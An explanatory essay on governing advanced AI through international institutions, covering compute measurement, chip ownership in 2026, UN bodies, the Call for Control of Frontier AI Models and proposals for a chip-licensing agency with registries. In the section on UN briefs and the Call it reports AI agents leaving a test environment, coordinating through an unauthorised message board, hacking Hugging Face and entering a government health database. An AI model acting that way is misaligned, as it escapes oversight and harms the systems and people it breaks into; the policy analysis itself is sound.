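# Governing advanced AI through global institutions: who gets computing power and how individuals are protected

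## Computing power as something institutions can govern

Institutions govern advanced artificial intelligence (AI) by setting rules for people and organisations. These rules determine who may build the most capable systems, who owns the machines those systems run on, and what a person can do when a government or company uses such a system against them. Much of this work focuses on computing power, or "compute", because the most capable AI needs very large amounts of it and because computers, unlike software, are physical objects that somebody has to make, house and power.

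Engineers working on technical safety instead try to make a model behave well through its training or code. Even if they succeeded completely, and the model carried out every instruction of its operator without error, a security ministry could use it to read a whole population's messages and pick out dissidents, and the engineers' success would only make the tool more dependable. Developers do train models to refuse such orders, but whoever holds a model can retrain it, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) notes that cheap changes after training can make a model less safe.

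Institutions cannot replace the engineering either. Even if a treaty put every large data centre under lawful, well-meaning owners, those owners could still train a system that pursues goals nobody intended. Sastry and colleagues point out that this could happen inside a company before any customer uses the model. It might even be worse there, because an internal model may have access to private code and to its own weights, the trained numbers that make up the model.

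### What compute is and how to count it

Researchers measure compute by the number of chips, their speed, or the number of operations they perform. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI. Such chips are usually compared with Nvidia's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) for data centres.

In training, chips build a model by processing vast quantities of text or other data and adjusting the model's weights step by step. Inference is running the finished model to get answers or actions. A training run takes far more compute than a single answer, but popular services produce billions of answers, and Sastry and colleagues conclude that most AI compute goes to inference. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

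The compute that goes into training is a product of four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation × time

A hypothetical training run uses 20,000 H100s for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second at a precision common in training. The chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so their assumed utilisation is 40 percent.

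20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 6 × 10^25 FLOP

A US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The cluster in the example would pass that threshold after about 145 days. An outsider can often estimate the number of chips and their speed, but a regulator depends largely on the operator for the other two numbers.

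### Four properties of the hardware

AI also needs data, algorithms and skilled people, so the decision to govern hardware needs justification. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is suitable because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because a few companies dominate its supply chain. They rate compute "high" on all four counts and rate no other input "high" on any. These ratings are judgements by people who favour the approach, not measurements, and compute has each property only imperfectly.

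**Detectability.** Twenty thousand H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting storage or cooling. A site of that size needs permits, a large power connection and a building that satellites can photograph. *Huawei Horinger*, an entry in the data centre directory kept by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, with 170 megawatts of power for the computers. The estimate is based on satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment, company disclosures and what is known of Huawei's chips. But satellite images show little about what the computers are being used for. To tell a training run from ordinary cloud business, a regulator needs reports from the operator, which raise privacy problems. A determined government might also build underground, though as of 2024 nobody had demonstrated this for an AI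 supercomputer.

**Excludability.** While one person is using a chip's computing power, nobody else can use it, and whoever holds the chip can cut a user off by disconnecting it. Access to ideas can't be cut off this way. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

Physical goods can also get past controls. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illicitly through 2025 despite US export controls, with a median estimate of 660,000. Even the low end is three and a half times Horinger's computing power. Epoch AI estimated the range in two ways, by tracing chips as they left legitimate supply chains and by estimating the size of the vendors who resold them inside China. The two results overlap substantially, which makes the estimate somewhat more credible, but the top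 of the range is more than five times the bottom.

Computing power is **quantifiable** because chips can be counted and their specifications are published. To add up different kinds of chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts them into H100-equivalents. It divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations (a fast, low-precision kind of arithmetic) by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. The peak rate of Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

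Besides peak speed, a chip's memory and its links to other chips matter a good deal for inference. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which work through multi-step tasks, grew 4.6 times in a year in which raw compute grew 2.6 times. An agreement that capped raw compute would have missed a large part of that growth.

The supply chain for advanced AI chips depends on very few firms at several steps. A company, most often Nvidia, designs the chip. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones, using extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands can supply. Other factories make the high-speed memory, and packaging plants join memory and processor into a finished unit. Server makers then assemble the machines, which data-centre owners install and often rent out.

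Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of data-centre GPU design at over 90 percent. That figure excludes AI chips that are not GPUs, which now provide a large amount of computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google's own TPUs amounted to almost 4 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The manufacturing stages look harder to bypass. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank on security policy, describes chip production as a binding constraint on the growth of AI compute and says that new capacity takes years to build. A buyer whom the existing suppliers turn away therefore has few alternatives.

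China is building its own supply chain, which could in time weaken this property. Its output is still small. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory.

### Where control of hardware runs out

Researchers keep finding ways to achieve the same abilities with less computation. Suppose, for illustration, that the requirement halves every year. A model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need an eighth of that in three years, and the cluster of 20,000 chips could train it in 18 days instead of 145. A legal threshold fixed at 10^26 would then miss the kind of model it was written to cover. Better algorithms also help the owners of the biggest clusters, so they will probably continue to build the most capable models. But within a few years, abilities that once required a famous company's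 data centre come within reach of people whom no regulator is watching.

Some dangerous models may not need much compute. The 2023 executive order set a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The example cluster would pass it in about three and a half hours.

China offers a partial test of how much compute matters. The careers and research charity 80,000 Hours reports in *China's AI runs on American chips* that the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, although the United States has roughly 16 times China's computing power. This seems to weaken the case for governing AI through chips, but the article concludes instead that Chinese developers could not keep up without American help. National totals are also a poor guide to how much compute goes into one model, since most chips in either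 country are used for other work. Still, the American lead in hardware has so far produced a lead of months in models, so anyone designing an institution around compute should expect it to delay others more than exclude them.

The other main limit on governing computing power is that trained models can be copied. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, but running one copy takes perhaps a few dozen. Once a developer publishes the weights, or someone steals them by hacking or with an insider's help, controlling the original cluster doesn't stop others from running copies. Most of the leading Chinese AI companies publish their best models for anyone to download.

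Sastry and colleagues argue for regulating AI early because regulators cannot find every copy of a model in use, and some harms spread far beyond the place of use. A design for a new pathogen, for example, can do damage wherever someone sends it. They conclude that rules on how people use models need to be paired with rules on training, when compute is easiest to see. The argument seems right about where oversight has the best chance of working, but it also implies that a failure during training is very hard to repair later.

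### Who holds AI compute in 2026

"Holding" compute can mean having the chips on one's territory, owning them, or using them. Published figures vary widely depending on which of these the researchers counted.

Earlier estimates by country added up the large clusters that researchers could identify. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) took this approach and cautioned that a machine's location does not show who uses it, because customers can rent it remotely. Such counts can also miss clusters that are kept secret. US Federal Reserve staff treat the Chinese figures in such data as a lower bound because so little about China's computing infrastructure is public (Federal Reserve, 2026).

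An Epoch AI estimate published in October 2026, based on customs records and domestic production data, found that 72 percent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries together had less than a fifth. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the estimate, explains that the method works because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. According to the report, the American share was 78 percent for the first half of 2026. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, the report adds, almost twice its share of computing power, because many of those chips are less powerful.

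Customs records also have gaps. China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in exports to China. Epoch AI considers this mismatch consistent with smuggling.

Ownership is even more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter, while all Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent. These figures are medians from a statistical model based on company accounts, capital spending and analysts' estimates, and the margins of error are wide for some firms.

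China's 5 percent share by ownership is consistent with its 10 percent share by location. The ownership count stops at the end of 2025 and leaves out smuggled chips; adding the median smuggling estimate would raise China's share to roughly 8 percent. The size of the American lead still depends on the measure. The United States hosts about seven times as much computing power as China, while five American companies own about fourteen times as much as all Chinese companies combined, counting machines anywhere in the world.

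The use of chips follows a third pattern. OpenAI and Anthropic, two developers of frontier models, rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* gives a best guess that these two and Elon Musk's xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation worldwide. By the same guess, Google DeepMind used slightly under half of Google's chips. Meta's AI laboratory used a share of Meta's. Much of the remaining compute did other work, such as choosing advertisements or serving other cloud customers. Inspecting only OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would therefore probably cover less than a quarter of the world's working chips, many of them owned by other companies.

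The United Nations' scientific panel on AI described the same concentration in a preliminary report in July 2026, which McNeil (2026) quotes and criticises in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*. The panel found that AI's main inputs are concentrated in "a handful of firms in a handful of countries". It warned that countries relying on foreign models and cloud services may gain access to AI while losing practical control over it. McNeil adds that a domestic data centre may not prevent this if it still runs on Nvidia's chips, Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud and OpenAI's models.

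At present, the market largely determines who gets compute, within limits that governments set through measures such as export controls. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes an alternative to both the market and the state, a commons in which the people who depend on a resource hold it jointly and make its rules. Pools of chips shared among countries could take that form. But no way of dividing the chips will give everyone enough to build a frontier model, and an institution that can withhold compute from a reckless developer can also withhold it from a critic. People and countries without compute will therefore need other protections.

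## The international bodies that exist and what they can decide

Governments with little computing power can raise the matter in several international bodies. Most are new, and nearly all can only study, discuss or recommend. The table lists the main ones as they stood in early December 2026.

| Body | Who belongs | What it may do | Whom it can bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts | Assess evidence and publish reports | Nobody |
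| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Governments, with other interested groups taking part | Discuss and share practice | Nobody |
| AI for Good Global Commission | More than 40 heads of state, UN officials and executives | Promote wider access to AI | Nobody |
| AI summits (New Delhi, February 2026) | Governments that choose to attend | Issue declarations | Nobody |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | 38 signatory states, led by China | Run joint projects, share technology, align national strategies | Its founding agreement binds states that ratify it, but it makes no rules for developers |
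| US–China dialogue on AI | Two governments | Talk, including about AI incidents | No third country |
| UN Security Council | 15 states, five of them with a veto | Take decisions on threats to peace; on frontier AI it has held a briefing | Every UN member, if it took such a decision |

### Evidence and discussion at the United Nations

The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue grew out of *Governing AI for Humanity*, a report by an advisory group to UN Secretary-General António Guterres. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, credit the report with moving the UN from stating principles to designing institutions. Their own organisation had proposed such a panel to the advisory group, so they are not neutral.

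Guterres presented the preliminary report on 1 July 2026 alongside the Panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). Besides the concentration of AI's inputs, the report covers human rights violations, harm to women and children, and damage to democratic institutions. *From AI to 'killer robots'* (2026), a summary by the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC), reports that the Panel also warned that AI could cause catastrophic harm, on its own or through malicious use.

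Between full reports, the Panel publishes shorter thematic briefs. In September it described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents had left their test environment in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Publishing an analysis two months after an incident is quick for a UN body, but the Panel relies on outsiders for much of what it can learn. Help from experts at AI laboratories and safety institutes is voluntary, though Guterres encouraged them to engage with the Panel when the brief came out, as WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reported.

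A further brief, released the day before November's summit in Barbados, dealt with testing. Models still perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. A model that passes its safety tests in English might therefore fail in the country that buys it. This gives countries a reason to run their own tests, even if an international body one day runs some for all of them.

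Governments are supposed to take up such evidence at the Global Dialogue, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The General Assembly resolution behind it, summarised in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, provides for discussing cooperation, sharing lessons and holding open debates, but gives the Dialogue no power to adopt rules. Guterres told the opening session that the Panel would supply the evidence and the Dialogue "must now give the world direction", according to a United Nations record of his speech. He later said that 111 of the countries present had never taken part in any discussion on AI. If that is right, the meeting included countries that the smaller clubs had not, although it decided nothing.

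UN officials do not expect the UN to do much more soon. In Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (2026), a report from Geneva, Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, calls agreement among the 193 member states "almost impossible". Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU), says binding global frameworks are essentially unattainable in the present political climate.

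The ITU helped launch the AI for Good Global Commission that same week. Its members include executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft, but nobody from civil society or from the US or Chinese governments. It is modeled on a commission on broadband founded in 2010. Fifteen years later, a quarter of the world's population was still offline, though nobody knows how many would have been without that commission.

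Technical standards may have more effect. In March 2025 the ITU adopted a recommendation on how to benchmark foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind many products. Companies are free to ignore it, but if a government copies a standard into law or a large buyer writes it into a contract, companies have to meet it to sell there. Stokel-Walker reports that a Chinese state-backed academy leads the work of turning the recommendation into a testing system, and that Western executives pay little attention to standards committees. His sources mostly work in standards bodies and have reason to think standards important, but the people who write a test do have a large say in what counts as safe.

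### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal that goes beyond what the UN bodies can do. Støre said he was responding to worries voiced by people inside AI companies, according to *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (Anews, 2026). The appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), also mentions recent cases in which AI systems got round testing safeguards and broke into real-world systems.

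The signatories want companies to develop transparent safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators to judge the risks. They want governments and regional organisations to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and make sure that countries in every region can get scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They also want UN members to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". This institution would set standards, enable verification, and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which extra duties or international consultation begin.

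Suppose governments chose as their threshold the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help. Someone would have to test each new model for this ability, which requires access that the developer controls. The tester or the developer would then have to report a positive result, and the institution would call the states together. The signatories do not say what such a meeting could decide, and it might only hear the evidence.

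Unlike the compute thresholds in the revoked US order of 2023, a threshold of this kind does not become obsolete when algorithms improve. But it is harder to check, because satellite images cannot show what a model can do.

Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The text he signed is more cautious. "Enable verification" could mean little more than agreeing on methods, and the request for "mandatory" testing is addressed to companies, without specifying who would make it mandatory. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the Call binds nobody, sets up no agency and names no thresholds.

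Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed at the launch, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. By 20 November the total had reached 32 states and the Commission, according to the UN News article *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), published in Global Issues. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign at the launch. Guterres endorsed the idea of an institution straight away.

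Many of the signatories are middle powers, countries with some wealth or diplomatic weight but far less AI computing power than the United States or China. Their economies run partly on models that foreign companies build, and they can suffer when those models go wrong. Two days after signing, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Such governments have good reason to want incident reports and outside testing, and they give up little by asking, since most of the duties would fall on developers elsewhere. The signatories also ask that oversight not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits, which probably made the text easier for poorer countries to sign.

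AlgorithmWatch, a civil-rights group in Berlin, thinks the leaders have misidentified the problem. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that governments are losing control of companies rather than of a technology. He says a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on, but the European Union and the United States could act now by enforcing existing EU legislation and laws against computer hacking, with prison terms for executives or fines in the billions.

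He is surely right about speed. But his remedy depends on two authorities being willing to use the laws they have, and it gives a country such as Kenya no say if they are unwilling. Governments can hold talks and enforce the law at the same time, as long as the talks don't become an excuse for not enforcing it.

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a summit that produced the Paris Call for AI Security, which by his count on 23 November had been signed by 18 heads of state or government and 11 AI leaders. He has proposed making agreement to its principles a condition of access to markets, according to allAfrica (2026), citing the UN's news service. That would give a voluntary text some force, since a developer that refused would lose customers. The pressure would be stronger in a large market such as the European Union, which few developers would give up, than in a small island state.

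### The Security Council's unused power

The Security Council is the only body in the table whose decisions the UN Charter obliges all member states to carry out. On 23 September France, which held the Council's presidency that month, convened a briefing on frontier AI under its foreign minister. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an account from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control.

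The Council deals with international peace and security, so France had to show that AI belonged on the Council's agenda. France argued that AI gives more people access to expertise in cyber operations, biology and chemistry, which has both peaceful and harmful uses. By that reasoning, a frontier model raises some of the same concerns as the spread of weapons.

The argument may have put AI on the Security Council's agenda, but it doesn't bring the Council closer to a decision. The United States and China are both permanent members, and either can veto a resolution. The only UN body that could order states to restrain their AI developers therefore needs the consent of the two states where most frontier developers are based. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, who spoke for the United States at the briefing, accepted that countries should talk about AI but rejected any move towards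 "global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation.

### Why Washington and Beijing want different things

The United States takes part in international work on AI as long as the result is voluntary. It signed the declaration of the first AI summit in Britain in 2023, but refused to sign the 2025 summit's statement and warned about regulation, according to The Daily Tribune's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*. In February 2026 it signed again, in New Delhi, along with China and 84 other countries. That declaration contained no concrete commitment to regulate, according to the AFP report in The Star, *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026). One of the declaration's products is a "Trusted AI Commons", an explicitly non-binding collection of shared tools and benchmarks.

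The United States has mostly preferred to let the market lead AI's development. It has another reason to be cautious about global rules because it hosts most of the world's AI compute, so it would carry most of the burden of any such rule while casting one vote among 193. An American official could reasonably ask why governments with no frontier developers should set limits for those that have them. Middle powers answer that AI incidents affect their countries whether or not they have developers.

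The United States has its own supply-chain group, Pax Silica, which coordinates the resources and raw materials needed for compute. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*, citing the *South China Morning Post*, describes Pax Silica as an effort to secure AI and chip supply chains from China, and WAICO as its competitor.

China's government presents the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) as an answer to the developing world's needs. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* notes that none of them belongs to the G7 or the European Union. In a speech the next day, President Xi Jinping offered developing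 countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars. He also opposed stretching the concept of national security and called for AI to stay under human control, the latter reported in InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026).

That last remark referred to American export controls, which keep the most advanced chips from Chinese buyers on national security grounds. China therefore has an obvious interest in an organisation whose members regard access to technology as a matter of fairness. Some members share its grievance. At WAICO's first summit, in Beijing, an Iranian official demanded affordable and non-discriminatory access to computing power and models for all countries, according to the Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Despite China's motive, the offer of training can still be useful to a country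 that has few others.

La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* reports that WAICO has since grown to 38 signatories and that China was the first to ratify the agreement. It is less certain whether the agreement has come into force. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) says it did so on 26 November, but Russia's decree accepting the agreement took effect the same day, and the date may apply only to the decree. The Klerk.ru article lists the organisation's tasks as exchanging experience and technology, aligning national strategies, running joint research and teaching, and bringing AI into industry and medicine. *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South* (Schoemaker, 2026) classes WAICO as a body for cooperation rather than rule-making.

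WAICO has not split the world into two camps so far. Kazakhstan's president signed the Call for Control and also praised WAICO as a possible leading institution for global AI, and Guterres attended the signing in Shanghai. In November China's ambassador in Washington publicly invited the United States to join.

The two governments also talk directly. In late September they announced a dialogue on AI, and the Center on International Cooperation describes a narrow deal between them on AI incidents. An arrangement like this can work without any institution. If an AI agent running in an American data centre began attacking Chinese hospitals, a call from Washington might persuade Beijing that the attack was an accident, and the two sides could work together to stop it. Both governments have a strong interest in avoiding such a misunderstanding, which is presumably why they could agree on this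 when they agree on little else. Other countries are not part of the dialogue, even though such an attack might hit one of them.

### What Bridgetown asked for

Barbados and the UN held the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety for small states on 23 November. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said that many countries lack the means to test models built elsewhere or to prepare for incidents. By his figures, high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, complained that small states often have no say in the rules that affect them. She wants governments to be able to cut off a foreign model in an emergency. She also warned that inequality will grow if the capacity to build and govern AI stays in a few rich regions, according to TechCentral.ie's *UN chief Guterres calls for global framework to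 manage risks*.

Schoemaker, who works at the United Nations University, explains why the states with the least leverage prefer the UN to clubs and defend it most strongly. They belong to the UN by right, whereas each club chooses its own members. A country with something to trade can bargain its way into a club, but a country with nothing to trade gets compute and standards on terms it cannot set.

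At the end of the summit, Guterres asked member states "to develop within the next year" a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent and credible oversight, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support for countries that cannot afford these things. Three days earlier, Gill had said of the plan, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation". Countries would use the framework to build national systems. Guterres wants those systems to be compatible, with comparable assessments and common terms, though he has said no single model fits everyone.

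The summit's closing document, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also proposed regional pools of chips. The Berliner Zeitung reports that the document is a political appeal from the two hosts with no firm funding, and says it found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. The United States was due to send a senior diplomat, and organisers expected Chinese experts to attend. Military uses of AI were not on the agenda.

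The deadline looks optimistic. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to get 193 governments to agree or accept an agreement among fewer. At another point that day, Guterres asked states only to "begin discussions", which seems more realistic.

A framework without legal force could still change what governments do. Schoemaker cites the UN's Universal Periodic Review, in which states examine one another's human rights records, and the International Monetary Fund's regular reviews of its members' economies. He says such mutual evaluation has changed how states behave without any binding authority. For AI, each government might publish how it tests models, and others could question the results. But these reviews examine governments, and much of what matters about a frontier model is known only to the company that trained it, so a government with no power over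 that company would have little to report.

### Powers that no international body has

Before the Scientific Panel began its work, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, sorted existing initiatives by what they covered. Its tracker, *Global Governance of AI*, lists none for compliance or emergency response. There is still none for compliance, and the US–China deal on incidents has since filled only a small part of the gap in emergency response, for those two countries.

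No international body can require developers worldwide to submit a model for testing before release, or to report to it when something goes wrong. None can license or halt a training run, or send inspectors into data centres to count the chips and check what they are running. No body is responsible for ruling that a model has crossed a capability threshold, so nothing would yet trigger the meeting of states that the Call for Control proposes. The Security Council could in principle order some of this, but only if none of its five permanent members vetoed it.

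Governments hold many of these powers at home, and the European Union has AI legislation that applies across its member states. The United States already uses export controls to decide how many advanced chips other countries may buy. It does this on its own authority, and the countries affected have no vote.

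## An agency that sets rules, licenses chip supply and checks compliance

Researchers have proposed several bodies that could take on these missing powers. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, sort the possibilities into four models:

- A Commission on Frontier AI would gather experts to work out what science can say about the risks and opportunities of advanced AI.
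- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set international safety standards, help governments put them into practice and perhaps check that they comply.
- A Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies, would develop or buy advanced AI and widen access to it.
- An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers the computing power and models they need to study how to make AI safer.

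The UN's Scientific Panel now does much of the first job. Nobody does the second, which would give an international body some power over developers.

Ho and colleagues see two reasons to create a rule-setting organisation. First, if every country writes its own safety rules, small regulators have to do work they lack the staff for, and companies have to satisfy dozens of regimes. Second, a government that makes its developers test carefully may suspect that a rival lets its own developers skip the tests, and an outside monitor could reassure it.

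Monitoring can be more or less intrusive. Under the Paris climate agreement, governments report on themselves. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the Financial Action Task Force, which combats money laundering, check whether governments have adopted good rules and, in some cases, whether they enforce them. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) enter nuclear facilities. It is harder to get governments to agree to more intrusive monitoring.

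States also need a reason to join. Many refuse flights from places that lack ICAO certification, and they could likewise refuse AI products from uncertified countries. They could also withhold chips and AI technology from those countries. Refusing products would hurt the United States and China, whose companies sell AI abroad, while withholding chips would hurt nearly everyone else.

Several of the paper's authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, which such an organisation would regulate, but they are fairly frank about the difficulties. International standards take a long time to write, and a frontier model may be outdated and available everywhere within a year. Billions of people use AI, so the organisation would also have to decide which systems not to regulate.

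### National rules, an agency and a chip agreement

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a version of this organisation that offers access to chips as the incentive to join. His design has three layers, two of which he borrows from nuclear governance.

The bottom layer is national law. A company planning a training run above a compute threshold, initially about 10^26 FLOP, would have to tell its government beforehand and submit a risk assessment. Later, as models become more dangerous, it might also need the regulator's approval. It would have to protect the model's weights from theft, report on its large data centres, and let independent testers examine the model before release. Belfield bases the rules on compute because a regulator can know it before training starts. He would prefer to base them on what a model can do, but developers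 often learn this only after training, when someone could already steal the model.

An International AI Agency would sit above the national regulators and develop common standards, monitor compliance and help countries gain access to AI. Helping with access matters politically. The IAEA has a similar duty to spread the peaceful uses of nuclear energy, which gives countries without nuclear weapons something in return for accepting inspections. Belfield's agency would certify states whose AI rules and enforcement meet the agreed standard. It would also examine individual companies and data centres, a task that a rival proposal by the political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues mostly leaves to national governments.

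The top layer, a Secure Chips Agreement, gives certification its force. States that join it promise not to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency has not certified. Belfield thinks the agreement needs the active support of only five producers: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. (He adds a fourth institution, a joint project in which the United States and its allies would build frontier AI themselves.)

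He expected all this to grow out of arrangements that existed in 2024, such as joint testing by national AI safety institutes. Another of those arrangements, the US federal reporting rule with a threshold of 10^26 operations, ended when the executive order behind it was revoked. This weakened the bottom layer in the country that hosts most of the world's AI compute.

### One country orders 50,000 chips

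Suppose a country with no large AI data centre wants to buy 50,000 chips as fast as Nvidia's H100. At 40 percent utilisation, they could perform 10^26 FLOP in 58 days, so the country's first large cluster could train a model that falls under the strictest rules. The import and the reports in this example follow Belfield's design, but the incident and the suspension procedure were added for illustration.

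The country's parliament first passes a law with the required notifications, security rules and tests, and sets up a regulator. This step can fail without being noticed, because a law is easy to copy from another country and a regulator with six employees looks the same in legal documents as one with sixty.

The agency's auditors then visit. They can read the law, interview the regulator's staff and perhaps run a drill, but they can't watch the country enforce its rules on data centres it hasn't built yet. The agency would probably have to certify the country partly on trust. It could limit the risk by approving the chips in batches of 10,000, with another audit before each batch.

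The auditors would recommend whether to certify, but the agency's member governments would probably decide by vote. Some of them have chips to sell, and an order of this size is worth well over a billion dollars, which could influence their votes. Others might vote for an ally or against a neighbour.

The agency owns no chips, so a country it certifies still needs the exporting governments to license the sale, and they can refuse for reasons of their own. They could also break their promise and supply a country that the agency has rejected. If they approve the sale, a registry records each chip's serial number when it leaves the factory and again when it arrives. A dishonest reseller might divert 5,000 of the chips in between to a buyer somewhere else.

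Once the data centre opens, its operator reports how many chips each large customer uses to the national regulator, which passes summaries to the agency. One customer rents 40,000 chips for 75 days to train an AI model but describes the job as weather modelling. The run passes 10^26 FLOP on about the 72nd day. The regulator finds out only when thieves steal the model's weights and offer them for sale.

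The right response depends on who was at fault. If the customer deceived a careful regulator, the country can prosecute the customer and should probably keep its certificate. If the regulator had reason to be suspicious and didn't ask questions, the agency should never have certified the country. Auditors can find out some of this, but the member governments would again have to vote, this time with the accused government lobbying them.

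If they suspend the certificate, the exporting states stop the next shipment, but the 50,000 chips already in the country keep running, and nobody can recall the stolen weights. Suspension is far too slow to stop an emergency. However, Belfield argues that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because new generations make them outdated within years or even months. That makes suspension a real penalty for a government that wants to stay at the frontier, and he would let the country regain access once it complied.

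### Checking what the chips are doing

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) separates rules, enforcement and verification, and compares them with income tax. The tax code sets what people owe, employers withhold tax from wages, and auditors check the accounts later. In the example, the country had rules and the exporters enforced them at the border, but nobody verified the customer's claims in time.

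An agency's ability to check compliance depends partly on which mechanisms are ready to use. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviews 20 technical and administrative mechanisms and grades how close each is to use. Some have more than one grade because a simple version exists but a stronger one does not. The table lists the main mechanisms.

| Readiness | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
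| Usable now | Cloud companies' billing records; rough monitoring of power use; on-site inspection; export controls; licences based on a company's own reports |
| Needs engineering but no basic research | Identity checks on cloud customers; chip registries; software that checks a chip's location |
| Needs research and development | Counters on the chip that measure training compute securely; proof of how a developer trained a model; off-switches built into the chip |
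| Speculative | Chips that start a large training run only after several governments have signed |

A chip registry works like a land register. Owners record each sale, and if a chip goes missing, the last recorded owner has to explain. Inspectors can check a random sample instead of every chip. If 1,000 of a country's 50,000 chips have disappeared, a check of 200 random serial numbers has a 98 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If only 50 have disappeared, the chance falls to about 18 percent, but 50 chips are of little use for frontier training.

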